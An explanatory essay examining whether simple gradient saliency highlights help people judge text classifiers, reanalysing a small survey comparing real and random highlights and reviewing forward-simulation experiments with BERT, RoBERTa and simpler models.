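# Do simple gradient saliency explanations help people judge whether a text classifier is right for the right reasons?

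## Gradient highlights and the idea of being right for the right reasons

A text classifier is a program that labels a piece of writing, such as a product review as positive or negative, or an online comment as toxic or acceptable. Since about 2018, the strongest classifiers have been large neural networks. Their decisions depend on many millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading them. Researchers have therefore built tools that explain one decision at a time, usually by colouring the words that most affected the output. They hope the coloured words will help people tell whether the classifier relies on sensible evidence.

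Simple gradient saliency, also called the vanilla gradient, is one of the oldest of these tools and one of the fastest to run. According to the online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced it in 2014 to score each pixel of an image by the derivative of a classifier's output with respect to that pixel. In text, the method scores words instead of pixels, and a highlight shows the highest-scoring words.

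*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) includes an example that shows why gradient highlights are appealing. BERT, a language model, was asked to fill in a missing word in a sentence about someone who rushed to the emergency room "to see her patient". Its top guess was "nurse", at 47.1%, with "doctor" at 10.0%. The gradient scores highlighted "emergency" and "her", and Wallace and colleagues concluded that BERT was using the pronoun's gender. If that inference is sound, the highlights let a reader quickly spot a bias that accuracy figures would not reveal.

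It is less clear whether ordinary readers can make such inferences. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) showed 56 people highlights from the same toolkit, mixed with highlights of randomly chosen words. They concluded that simple gradients do not help people assess a model's accuracy or understand its internals. How much to rely on that conclusion depends partly on what a gradient score measures and partly on what it would mean for a classifier to have good reasons.

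### From words to a probability, and back

A sentiment classifier first cuts a review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks each token up in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a list of numbers that the classifier learned in training (768 of them per token in the smaller of BERT's two original versions). The network combines all the embeddings, layer by layer, into a single number f, the logit. A last step squeezes the logit into a probability with the sigmoid function:

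p = σ(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 that the review is positive, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) write their two-class classifiers in this form, both for BERT and an older kind of recurrent network.

A word such as "dull" can't change by a small amount, but the numbers in its embedding can, so we take derivatives with respect to those numbers. The derivative of f with respect to one of them is the rate at which the logit changes as that number rises and everything else stays fixed. The derivatives for one token form a vector g, the gradient for that token, with as many entries as the embedding. If the embedding moves by a small step δ, the logit changes by roughly g · δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. A single backward pass through the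 network computes the gradients for every token in the review, so the method takes little compute.

So the gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if a word's embedding shifted slightly. The shifted embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sensitivity is also different from the effect of removing the word, a distinction Lee (2022) draws in her lecture slides on the method.

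In practice, tools often differentiate the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, instead of the logit. Wallace and colleagues compute the loss as though the model's prediction were the correct answer, because they want to explain why the model made that prediction, right or wrong. For the two-class classifier above, the loss on a positive prediction is −log p, and its gradient for each token is −(1 − p) × g. The factor −(1 − p) is the same for every token in the review, so it reverses all the signs and shrinks all the gradients, by a factor of 100 if p is 0.99, but doesn't change how the tokens rank by gradient size.

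### One score per word

The gradient for a word is a vector, but a highlight needs one number per word. Two common ways to reduce the vector to a number are called "Grad L2 Norm" and "Grad · Input" in the guide to the *Learning Interpretability Tool* from PAIR, a research group at Google. According to the guide, both can give an important word a score near zero when the model's response has flattened out, a problem known as saturation.

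The L2 norm is the length of the gradient vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It equals the fastest rate at which the logit can change when the word's embedding moves a tiny distance. It does not depend on the direction of the embedding itself.

The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the word's embedding and adds up the results. It measures how the logit responds when the embedding is scaled up or down. It also gives a straight-line estimate of the word's contribution to the logit, meaning how much the logit would drop if the embedding were replaced with zeros. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it extrapolates from the slope at one point.

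Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, turn the dot products into shares. They take the absolute value of each, then divide by the total over all the tokens:

score of word i = |gᵢ · xᵢ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ · xⱼ|

where xᵢ is the embedding of word i and gᵢ its gradient. Consider an invented review, "Great, overlong film", which a classifier labels positive. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding has two entries, and the gradients are those of the logit for "positive".

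| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Dot product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| overlong | (1, −1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | −0.2 | 0.20 |
| film | (1, 1) | (0.6, −0.5) | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The dot product for "overlong" is negative, so on the straight-line estimate the word pushes the logit down, towards "negative", as one would expect. Taking the absolute value removes the sign. "Overlong" then gets a share of 0.20, twice that of "film", and a tool that highlights the top two words will mark "great" and "overlong" as the explanation of a positive prediction, even though "overlong" counted against it. A reader who assumes that every highlighted word supports the prediction will misread the classifier or have to invent a reason why being overlong would count in a film's favour.

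The length of the gradient is never negative, so it also cannot show whether a word raises or lowers the logit. It ranks the words differently, though. "Film" comes first because a small change to its embedding in the right direction would move the logit a good deal, even though the embedding itself does not point that way.

Dividing by the total also removes information about the overall size of the dot products. If the three dot products had been 0.007, −0.002 and 0.001, the shares would have been the same. A review in which no word has much influence is therefore highlighted as vividly as one in which a single word dominates.

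Rahimi and Jain's participants probably saw the dot-product score, but published descriptions of the tool disagree. The highlights came from the "simple gradient" method in AllenNLP Interpret, a toolkit from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of California, Irvine. Wallace and colleagues, who built the toolkit, reduce each gradient to its L2 norm and do not mention dividing by a total. A year later, four members of the same team, in the paper by Wang and colleagues, described the method with the formula above, which takes the absolute value of each dot product and divides it by the total. The documentation page, AllenNLP's *simple_gradient*, gives no formula and describes the output only as gradients "normalized and sanitized". "Normalized" fits the later description better but does not settle the question. Both scores discard the sign. This is a common default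 elsewhere too, and Captum, a widely used library for the same purpose, also returns absolute values unless the user asks otherwise.

This choice can completely change which words look important. Bastings and colleagues ran several methods on one film-review sentence and one BERT classifier. The word "eastwood" scored highest of all the words by gradient length and lowest by the dot product. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one, put it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain names with good reviews would find support in the gradient-length display but not in the dot-product one.

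### Four questions that are easy to run together

Suppose a person looks at a review, a predicted label and a few highlighted words, and comes away satisfied. There are at least four things the person might be satisfied about:

1. Is the prediction correct?
2. Does the highlight look convincing?
3. Does the highlight reflect what the classifier actually used?
4. Is what the classifier used a sound reason for the label?

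Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model works. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, because plausibility depends on the reader's judgment, not on how the model works. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) measure the two separately. They test plausibility by comparing the scored words with those that human annotators marked as important, and faithfulness by masking the high-scoring words and measuring how much the model's performance falls. They note that scores can agree with the annotators without explaining the model's predictions. A highlight that is merely plausible is not enough for someone looking for faults in a classifier, though Bastings and colleagues point out that it may still speed up a task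 such as text annotation.

A classifier can make a correct prediction with a plausible explanation even when the explanation is unfaithful and the prediction rests on a poor rule. Earlier researchers cited by Bastings and colleagues found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learn to disregard most of the text when it contains an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10". Such a classifier might correctly predict "negative" for the review "The acting is wooden and the last hour drags. 3 out of 10." If the highlight falls on "wooden" and "drags", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the rating alone produced the output. The rule is poor because the classifier will also label as negative a review that reads "My brother gave it 3 out of 10 and I cannot think why, I loved it."

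A person looking only at the screen can check only whether the label is correct and how the highlight looks. Checking whether the highlight is faithful requires experiments on the model, and judging whether the classifier's reasons are sound requires knowledge of the task and of the texts it will later classify. A person can use a highlight to judge soundness only if the highlight is faithful. Otherwise, they may be judging words the classifier never relied on.

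A faithful highlight is not enough either. If the highlight in the example fell on "3 out of 10" instead, it would be accurate, but many people would still accept it, since a low rating is excellent evidence of a low opinion. To object, they would have to think of the brother's rating, or of reviews on a site where nobody gives ratings.

### "Right for the right reasons"

The phrase entered machine learning as the title of a 2017 paper by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, *Right for the Right Reasons*. They wanted to prevent a model from doing well on its test data by relying on features that will not predict the label elsewhere. In their method, an annotator marks the input features that should not matter, and the training procedure adds a penalty that grows with the square of the model's gradient on those features. The model then has to predict correctly while staying insensitive to them.

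The gradient was thus part of the idea from the beginning. Ross and colleagues used it during training to steer the model away from reasons that a person had identified in advance as bad. A highlight instead shows the gradient of a model that has already been trained, and a person has to recognise a bad reason from it, often without knowing what to look for. Both uses assume that a gradient adequately represents a model's reasons.

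In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models scored well on the standard test by answering "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule mostly works on the standard data, so they wrote sentence pairs on which it fails. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced", in that order, but it does not follow that the actor danced. BERT and the other models they tried did well on the standard test but very badly on pairs of this kind.

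A rule of this sort is a shortcut. It relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. Bastings and colleagues define a shortcut as a learned decision rule that one would not expect to hold after "a slight distribution shift", meaning a modest change in the kind of text the classifier receives. So whether a rule is a shortcut depends on where the classifier is used. The rating in a film review is a useful cue on a site where every reviewer ends with their own rating, but it is unreliable elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues give a milder example, a model that tags a word as a location when it follows "in downtown", which is a fairly reasonable rule. They also describe a plainly bad one, used by an inference model that answered "contradiction" when the second sentence contained the word "politics".

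A highlight could in principle expose the "politics" rule, because the rule depends on a single visible word. For this reason, Bastings and colleagues test only shortcuts made of particular words, and they note that scores attached to single words are poorly suited to more abstract rules such as word overlap. The rule that McCoy and colleagues uncovered is abstract in this way. If a model wrongly infers that the actor danced, a faithful highlight might well fall on "actor" and "danced" in both sentences. A careful reader would also look at those words first, so the highlight doesn't show whether the model worked out who danced or just matched the words.

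## The survey that compared real highlights with random ones

Adel Rahimi of Procter & Gamble and Shaurya Jain of Singapore Management University were worried that people might fill gaps in an explanation with invented information, or fix on a misleading first impression, and end up trusting a faulty model. They tested this with a short questionnaire and posted the results in November 2022. Rahimi's entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, lists the paper only as a preprint, which means it was circulated without peer review. No journal or conference version or replication has turned up since.

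### Ten reviews, two kinds of highlight

Rahimi and Jain collected ten reviews, some of Amazon products and others of restaurants on Tripadvisor. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, labelled each one positive or negative. This version was trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. According to AllenNLP's documentation, it got 95.11% of the test set right.

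For five of the reviews, Rahimi and Jain computed the simple gradient and highlighted the five words with the highest scores, without showing which word ranked first. For the other five reviews, they highlighted random words, excluding the five that the gradient would have picked. They mention no other restriction. They shuffled the ten reviews into one questionnaire, printed RoBERTa's label with each, and sent it to email distribution lists. Rahimi and Jain do not report who the 56 participants were, what they knew about machine learning, or whether they knew that some of the highlights were random.

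For each review, participants had to judge whether, in Rahimi and Jain's words, "the highlighted words in the explanation strongly suggest alignment with the classification". In their view, an ideal participant would agree on all five real highlights and disagree on all five random ones. Participants earned a point for each answer that matched this ideal.

| | Average | Median | Range | Most common score |
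|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole questionnaire | 6.43 of 10 | 6 | 4–9 | 5 |
| Real highlights (a point for agreeing) | 4.02 of 5 | 4 | 2–5 | 4 |
| Random highlights (a point for disagreeing) | 2.41 of 5 | 2 | 0–5 | 2 |

Rahimi and Jain concluded that simple gradients are effective in helping users see which features mattered most to a prediction, because participants mostly agreed with the real highlights. They based their unfavourable conclusion, mentioned at the start, on participants' agreement with about half of the random highlights.

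The researchers suspected that participants saw the label and the coloured words together and made up a connection, a habit that later studies of how people read highlights examine more directly. They recognized that this undermines their first conclusion, since the same habit could explain much of the agreement with the real highlights. They left the question to future work.

### Reworking the numbers

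Rahimi and Jain's tables contain only averages, medians, ranges and modes, but some arithmetic recovers more. If all 56 people answered all ten questions, there were 280 answers about real highlights and 280 about random ones, and only one set of whole numbers fits the published averages:

| Reconstructed counts (arithmetic) | Agreed | Disagreed | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real highlights | 225 | 55 | 80.4% |
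| Random highlights | 145 | 135 | 51.8% |

A participant who agrees with everything scores 5 out of 10, getting all five points for the real highlights and none for the random ones. Someone who tosses a coin also scores 5 on average. The participants averaged 6.43, which is 1.43 points more than someone would average without looking at the highlights, and the most common score was 5.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for those 1.43 points, although Rahimi and Jain give no significance test. Scores ranged from 4 to 9 with a mean of 6.43, so their standard deviation could be at most about 2.5. With 56 participants, that gives a standard error of at most about 0.33, which puts the mean more than four standard errors above 5 (calculated here from the reported figures). As a group, participants did treat the two sets of highlights differently.

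How much can one person's agreement tell us about a highlight? Suppose that half of a pile of highlights are real and half are random, as in the survey. Before anyone looks, the chance that a given highlight is real is 50%. If a participant agrees with it, the chance becomes

0.804 / (0.804 + 0.518) ≈ 0.61

or 61%. Disagreement is more informative. It lowers the chance that the highlight is real from 50% to about 29%, because people rejected only 19.6% of the real highlights but 48.2% of the random ones.

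A raw score mixes up two things: how well people can tell real highlights from random ones, and how readily they agree with anything. Signal detection theory, a tool from the psychology of perception, separates them. The theory assumes that every highlight gives the reader some feeling of fit between the words and the label. The strength of this feeling varies from highlight to highlight along a bell curve, and the curve for real highlights sits further along the scale than the curve for random ones. A reader agrees whenever the feeling is stronger than some personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

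d′ = z(share agreeing with real) − z(share agreeing with random)

z turns a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1. In the survey, 80.4% gives 0.86 and 51.8% gives 0.05, so d′ is about 0.81. A d′ of 0 would mean people could not tell the two kinds apart.

The threshold is usually measured by c, which is minus the average of the two z values. Here c is −0.45, and a negative value means a bias towards agreeing. This bias lowered the participants' scores only slightly. On the theory's assumptions, somebody with the same d′ and no bias would score about 6.6 out of 10 instead of 6.4. The low total therefore comes mostly from limited ability to tell real highlights from random ones, and much less from the bias. On the same assumptions, a person who saw one real and one random highlight side by side would pick out the real one about 72% of the time.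 These figures pool 56 people and ten reviews, so they are a rough summary.

### Agreeing with a correct prediction is not a mistake

The survey was badly suited to testing the second conclusion, which is partly about accuracy. To assess a model's accuracy, people have to accept its correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Rahimi and Jain report no wrong predictions. They considered all ten accurate because of the 95.11% test result. If so, a participant who agreed with RoBERTa every time would have been right about all ten labels but would have scored 5.

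Even the assumption that all ten labels were correct is slightly doubtful. If RoBERTa was as accurate on product and restaurant reviews as on film reviews, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one error among ten reviews works out to about 39%. Rahimi and Jain do not mention checking the labels individually.

Researchers still run into this difficulty with newer systems. When a model is nearly always right, people who trust every answer are nearly always right too, so every type of explanation appears to work. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) therefore uses hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Rahimi and Jain's survey had the opposite form of this problem, because its scoring penalised people for trusting a model they took to be right.

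The survey also used only one model, and nobody had planted a fault in it. Unlike participants in the later experiments with deliberately flawed models, its participants had no second classifier for comparison and no planted shortcut to find. The survey therefore did not measure whether gradient highlights help people tell a good classifier from a bad one.

### Two ways to read the question

The question makes the answers harder to interpret. Rahimi and Jain describe it as a question about the highlighted words, but when they score and discuss the answers, they write about whether participants agreed with the prediction. These are different judgments, because someone can think that a review is obviously negative and also think that the words "table", "the" and "ordered" are no evidence of it.

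Some participants may well have judged the label while others judged the highlighted words. If, for illustration, 40% of the answers came from people who judged the label and always agreed because it was right, the other 60% would have to show 67% agreement with real highlights and 20% with random ones to produce the published averages. Those answers would have a d′ of about 1.3, which would make the people who gave them fairly critical readers. The averages are equally consistent with everyone judging the words and being fooled half the time.

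It would have helped to show another group only the reviews and labels, to measure how often people agree with the labels without highlights. For clear-cut reviews with correct labels, agreement could be close to 100%, which would mean that random highlights lowered it to 52% and participants were reacting against the bad explanations. If agreement without highlights were 40%, the random highlights would have persuaded some people to agree. Rahimi and Jain's conclusion depends on something like the second case, but they have no data that favours it.

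*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) had included this missing condition in an experiment four years earlier. Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones that paid workers had made up. The classifier was linear, meaning it added up a weight for each word, and it was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. One group of 80 people saw the classifier's label with each review. A second group also saw a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights, and a third saw a heatmap of ten randomly chosen words. Lai and Tan measured trust as how often people gave the same answer as the classifier.

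Trust was 78.7% with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, both significantly higher than with the label alone. The increase with random highlights is better evidence for Rahimi and Jain's suspicion than their own survey provides, although this experiment used a different kind of model and a different task.

The gap between real and random highlights was 5.3 percentage points, much smaller than the 28.6 in Rahimi and Jain's later survey. The task probably explains much of the difference. Most people know which words express a low opinion of a restaurant, so they can see that "table" is a poor reason for a negative label, but very few know which words give away a fake hotel review. Without any help, Lai and Tan's participants were right 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, so they had little to check the highlights against. If this is right, the 28.6-point gap may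 largely measure whether the coloured words sounded positive or negative.

Lai and Tan's test set also included the classifier's mistakes. In all five conditions that displayed a label, people followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant only in the condition that stated the classifier's 87% accuracy and in the condition with random highlights. People followed the classifier more when they saw the real heatmap, but the difference between correct and wrong labels was not significant there, so there is no clear sign that the heatmap helped them notice when the classifier was wrong.

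### Different reviews and a visible text

Lai and Tan used the same 320 reviews in every condition, so the texts cannot explain the difference in results between real and random highlights. Rahimi and Jain put real highlights on five reviews and random ones on five others, and they do not report how they divided the reviews.

This matters because some texts make random highlights look good. Consider two invented restaurant reviews:

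- "Lovely terrace, warm bread, a friendly waiter, superb lamb, perfect wine, and we will happily return."
- "We waited an hour for a table and then the fish arrived cold."

In the first review, the gradient might pick "lovely", "friendly", "superb", "perfect" and "happily". A random draw from the remaining words could easily include "warm" and "return", which a sensible person could accept as reasons for a positive label. In the second, once "waited", "hour" and "cold" are taken, only words like "table" and "fish" are left to draw. A person's verdict on a random highlight therefore depends heavily on how much evidence the review contains, and with only five reviews in each half, one or two unusual texts can change the average a lot.

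The published totals cannot rule this out. If everybody accepted two of the five random highlights, and only one person in five accepted the other three, there would still be about 145 agreements. The total would then reflect two odd reviews rather than a general human tendency. An agreement rate for each review would settle the question, but Rahimi and Jain report none. The missing rates also limit what a significance test could show. The standard error calculated earlier covers variation among people, and shows that another 56 people would probably respond similarly to these ten reviews, but not that people would respond similarly to ten others.

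The usual remedy is to swap the materials. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) reports an image classification experiment with 163 participants. The researchers randomly divided 24 images that the classifier had got wrong into two sets and counterbalanced them, so that the same images could appear with a highlighted region for some people and without one for others. Rahimi and Jain could have made a similar swap with their ten reviews by preparing a second version of the questionnaire.

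Participants in the survey could also read the whole review. They could tell that a complaint about cold fish was negative without any highlights, and may then have agreed without giving the coloured words much thought. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by showing crowd workers only the top-scoring words of a text, with a dot in place of every other word. Workers chose a label or answered "I don't know". Five workers saw each display, and the text counted as recognised if the correct label got more votes than any other answer.

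Workers recognised the labels of 75 out of 100 film reviews, all correctly labelled by a BERT classifier, when shown the top five words by vanilla gradient, compared with 25 when shown five random words. With 40 words, the figures were 85 and 54. The advantage was smaller on news articles with four possible topics, at 65 against 46 with five words. Lu and colleagues report that vanilla gradient did significantly better than random words on both collections.

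These results support a modest version of Rahimi and Jain's favourable conclusion. Words with high gradient scores tend to carry information about the label, and people can use it. But when Lu and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the word's embedding, as in the dot-product score described earlier, five words were enough for only 46 of the 100 film reviews, and this version was not significantly better than random words overall. If Rahimi and Jain's participants saw a dot-product score, as seems likely, the good result for the plain gradient may not apply to the highlights in their survey.

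Lu and colleagues then repeated the test with 100 film reviews that BERT had labelled wrongly. The top five gradient words led workers to the true label in 33 reviews, and five random words did so in 19. With ten words, the figures were 39 for the gradient and 45 for random words. Lu and colleagues take the fall from 75 to 33 as a sign that the gradient reflects the model's failure to pick up on the right words. That may partly explain the fall, but they also point out that the misclassified texts were more ambiguous to begin with. The published counts also do not separate workers who chose BERT's wrong label, which a faithful highlight should lead them to do, from workers who gave up.

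### The gradient as the answer key

Rahimi and Jain's survey awarded a point for each answer that matched the gradient. This would be fair if the gradient reliably identified the words that RoBERTa used, but they did not test that assumption. For example, they did not delete the highlighted words to see whether the label changed, or compare the gradient with another attribution method.

The scoring can therefore lower the score of a participant who judges well. A real highlight may include a word that counted against the prediction, as "overlong" did in the earlier example. A careful participant would object to such a word and lose a point, while someone who paid less attention would agree and gain one.

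The random highlights, conversely, may include words that mattered to RoBERTa. Rahimi and Jain excluded the five words with the highest gradient scores and assumed that the rest would often have little or no weight. They don't report the scores, and in a long review full of praise, the sixth and seventh words may have mattered almost as much as the fifth. If the gradient missed a word that RoBERTa relied on, that word could also be drawn at random. A participant who approved of it would have been marked wrong, even though the model did rely on that word.

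The 80.4% agreement with real highlights shows that people found the gradient's choice of words plausible. It would show that they had learned which features mattered to RoBERTa only if the gradient had highlighted those features. The 51.8% agreement with random highlights shows that people often accept a highlight that did not come from the gradient. Whether this left them understanding less about RoBERTa depends on how much they could have learned from the gradient.

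### What one person's approval is worth

Despite these objections, a narrower claim still holds, that a person's approval of a highlight is weak evidence that the highlight came from the model. In the survey, approval was about 1.55 times as likely for a real highlight as for a random one. This ratio can also be used when real and random highlights aren't equally common. If a faulty tool highlights random words 10% of the time, a given highlight has a 90% chance of being real before anyone looks at it. One person's approval would raise the calculated chance to about 93%, and one person's disapproval would lower it to about 79%. The developer would learn little from either response about whether the tool had worked.

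Lai and Tan's results suggest that approval can be even weaker evidence that a highlight is real when readers have no intuitions about the task. People followed the classifier's label in 78.7% of cases with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones, a ratio of only 1.07. If real and random highlights were equally common, seeing a person follow the label would raise the chance that the highlight was real from 50% to just under 52%. Following a label is not quite the same as approving of the words highlighted beside it, so this ratio is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. But it is lower, as one would expect if people judge highlights mainly by what they already know about the subject. If so, a developer who asks colleagues whether the highlights "look right" would get the least useful answers on tasks where people have little idea what evidence to look for.

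## Experiments in which people predict the model's output

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a test called forward simulation, or forward prediction, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). A person sees an input and an explanation and has to predict what the model will output, even if that output is wrong. The idea is that someone who understands why a model behaves as it does should be able to predict its output. Anyone can check the prediction by running the model, whereas an opinion about whether a highlight looks convincing can't be marked right or wrong without knowing what the model used.

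These experiments score people's guesses against the model's output, whereas Rahimi and Jain's survey scored answers against the gradient. A highlight that misrepresents the model should therefore lead people to guess wrong and score low.

### Answering the question yourself

A person can often predict a model without understanding it at all, by doing the model's job. If a review is plainly negative and the classifier is usually right, "negative" is a good guess whatever the highlight shows. Take a classifier with two labels that is right on a share a of the texts, and a person who reads the texts correctly a share h of the time and ignores the explanation. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person matches the classifier on a share

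a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

of the texts. The first term covers texts that both get right, and the second covers texts that both get wrong. If a and h are both 0.95, the person matches the classifier 90.5% of the time and has learned nothing about it.

*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) connects this problem to belief bias, the tendency to judge by prior beliefs instead of the evidence shown. Psychologists have studied this bias with logic puzzles. For example, if all birds are animals and no animals can fly, it follows that no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly. Time pressure strengthens the bias, and González and colleagues expect it to be common among crowd workers, who earn more per hour if they work fast.

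One remedy is to choose texts so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. With a = 0.5, the formula gives 50% for any value of h, so reading well no longer helps. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced their data this way and told participants so.

Balancing works fully only if people and classifiers misclassify different texts. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) ran forward prediction tests with language models in place of people, on sets where the classifier was right half the time. The language models were given a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. On several datasets they predicted the classifier's output correctly more than 70% of the time. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, so the language models must have reproduced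 at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because some texts lead any reader to the same mistake. People may differ from language models, but an ambiguous review can mislead a person and a classifier in the same way. Adding explanations, including scores for individual words, produced only small gains for three of the four language models, and the fourth did worse.

### A model that follows a crude rule

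González and colleagues tried another remedy, which was to use a model so unlike a human reader that knowing the correct answer would not help people predict its output. The task was reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a Wikipedia passage. Their good model was a BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, a standard collection of about 150,000 such questions. They trained a second BERT to find the last word of the question and answer with its first occurrence in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the good model should answer "9th century" and the second model should answer "recorded".

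The experiment had 123 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Each was assigned to one condition and answered about 35 questions. For each question, they marked the shortest span they expected the model to give and then saw the model's real answer. One group saw no highlights. The others saw the ten highest-scoring tokens highlighted. The scores came from either simple gradients or integrated gradients, computed for the start and end of the model's answer. González and colleagues do not say how they reduced each gradient to a single score. They treated the first 15 questions as practice and left them out of the main results.

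They also ran every condition on an adversarial version of the data, in which each passage contains a distractor sentence written to fool models but not people. The good model answered about 75% of the questions correctly and the crude one about 15%. The table shows the share of guesses that matched the model's answer and, in brackets, the share that matched the true answer.

| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Simple gradients |
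|---|---|---|---|
| Crude, ordinary | 16% (48%) | 58% (22%) | 69% (6%) |
| Crude, with distractors | 12% (34%) | 63% (18%) | 72% (15%) |
| Good, ordinary | 45% (46%) | 84% (88%) | 79% (81%) |
| Good, with distractors | 38% (48%) | 52% (35%) | 49% (60%) |

Without highlights, people did not work out the crude rule, even though they saw the model's answer after every question. They kept giving the true answer about three times as often as the model's. With simple gradient highlights, they nearly stopped giving the true answer and matched the model 69% of the time, significantly more often than with integrated gradients (58%). This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that simple gradient highlights can get people to predict the model's answer instead of the one they believe is true.

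The good model with distractors is closer to what a developer faces, because it is right often enough for people to trust it and its mistakes are scattered among its correct answers. People shown simple gradients predicted this model's answer 49% of the time, against 38% for people without highlights, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those shown gradients gave the true answer more often than the model's, which suggests that they were still partly answering for themselves. The crude model breaks the same rule-of-thumb expectations on nearly every question, so participants who notice the pattern once can use it for the rest of the session. They have no such pattern to use when a model makes only occasional mistakes.

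Each of the twelve conditions had only about ten participants, and the significance tests compared average accuracy per question, so they give little indication of how another ten people would have done. Dropping the first 15 questions as practice also affects the outcome. With all the answers included, simple gradients did better than integrated gradients in all four rows: 64% against 34%, 63% against 36%, 82% against 71% and 57% against 46%. The 57%, for the good model with distractors, was significantly above the 35% without highlights. If everyone answered 35 questions and every answer counted equally, the participants in that condition must have matched the model on roughly two-thirds of the practice questions and then got worse. That drop may be chance in a group of ten, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the 49%.

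These results are also hard to apply to classifiers because in reading comprehension the answer is part of the text, so a highlight can simply mark it. González and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that showing ten tokens keeps the problem under control. But ten tokens reduce a whole passage to a handful of candidates, and the researchers do not report how often the ten included the answer. With the good model on ordinary passages, people found the true answer to 46% of the questions without highlights and 81% with simple gradients, which suggests that the highlights often included the answer and showed people where to look. In the crude condition, too, a person could have clicked on a highlighted word without working out the rule.

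The 69% for the crude model is not comparable with a similar figure for a sentiment classifier, because a blind guess between two labels is right half the time, while a blind guess at a span is almost never right. Also, unlike a span, a classifier's label does not appear in the text.

### Guessing a label from highlighted words

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) ran forward prediction on two real classification tasks. The classifiers were small neural networks, much simpler than BERT. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, with 83% accuracy, and the other labelled messages as coming from a newsgroup about Christianity or one about atheism, with 94% accuracy. Crowd workers saw the whole text with ten or twenty words highlighted and guessed the classifier's label. The instructions warned them that the classifier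 could be wrong, and the texts included many of its mistakes. For the film reviews, 445 workers made 8,100 guesses, and for the newsgroup messages, 406 workers made 7,200.

Nguyen compared simple gradients with random highlights and two other attribution methods, word omission and LIME. Word omission deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's probability falls. LIME makes many copies of the text with words missing, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model to the results. Nguyen kept the gradient's sign, so the highlighted words were those that pushed the classifier towards the predicted label.

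| Share of guesses that matched the classifier | Film reviews | Newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
| Random highlights | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME (5,000 altered copies) | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Word omission | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Simple gradients | 85.1% | 79.0% |

Simple gradients thus did as well as the methods that need more computation. They also helped people predict the classifier's output when it was wrong. With ten words highlighted in each film review, people predicted its wrong label 77% of the time when gradients chose the words and 47% when the words were random (averaged here from Nguyen's separate figures for the two kinds of error). One negative review opens by calling Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive, then says the film is disappointing. The network labelled it positive, and an explanation that highlights "funniest" and "hilarious" makes the error easy to understand.

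There was no condition without highlights, so it is hard to say how much the gradients helped. The random highlights were an unusually weak baseline. When the classifier was right about a film review, people shown ten random highlights guessed its label only 57% of the time. Most people can surely tell whether a film review is favourable more often than that, so the random highlights must have made them worse at it. Nguyen's preparatory quiz may have contributed, because it used clear cases such as a review with only words like "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted. Workers who had learned to judge the label by the highlighted words would do badly when those words were random, so part of the 33-point gap may come from the harm done by bad highlights.

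Belief bias is easier to see on the newsgroup messages. Gradients raised the share of matching guesses from 66% to 77% when the classifier was right and from 51% to 77% when it was wrong (again with ten words, and averaged from Nguyen's figures). Readers who can tell an atheist's message from a Christian's need the highlights less when the classifier agrees with them.

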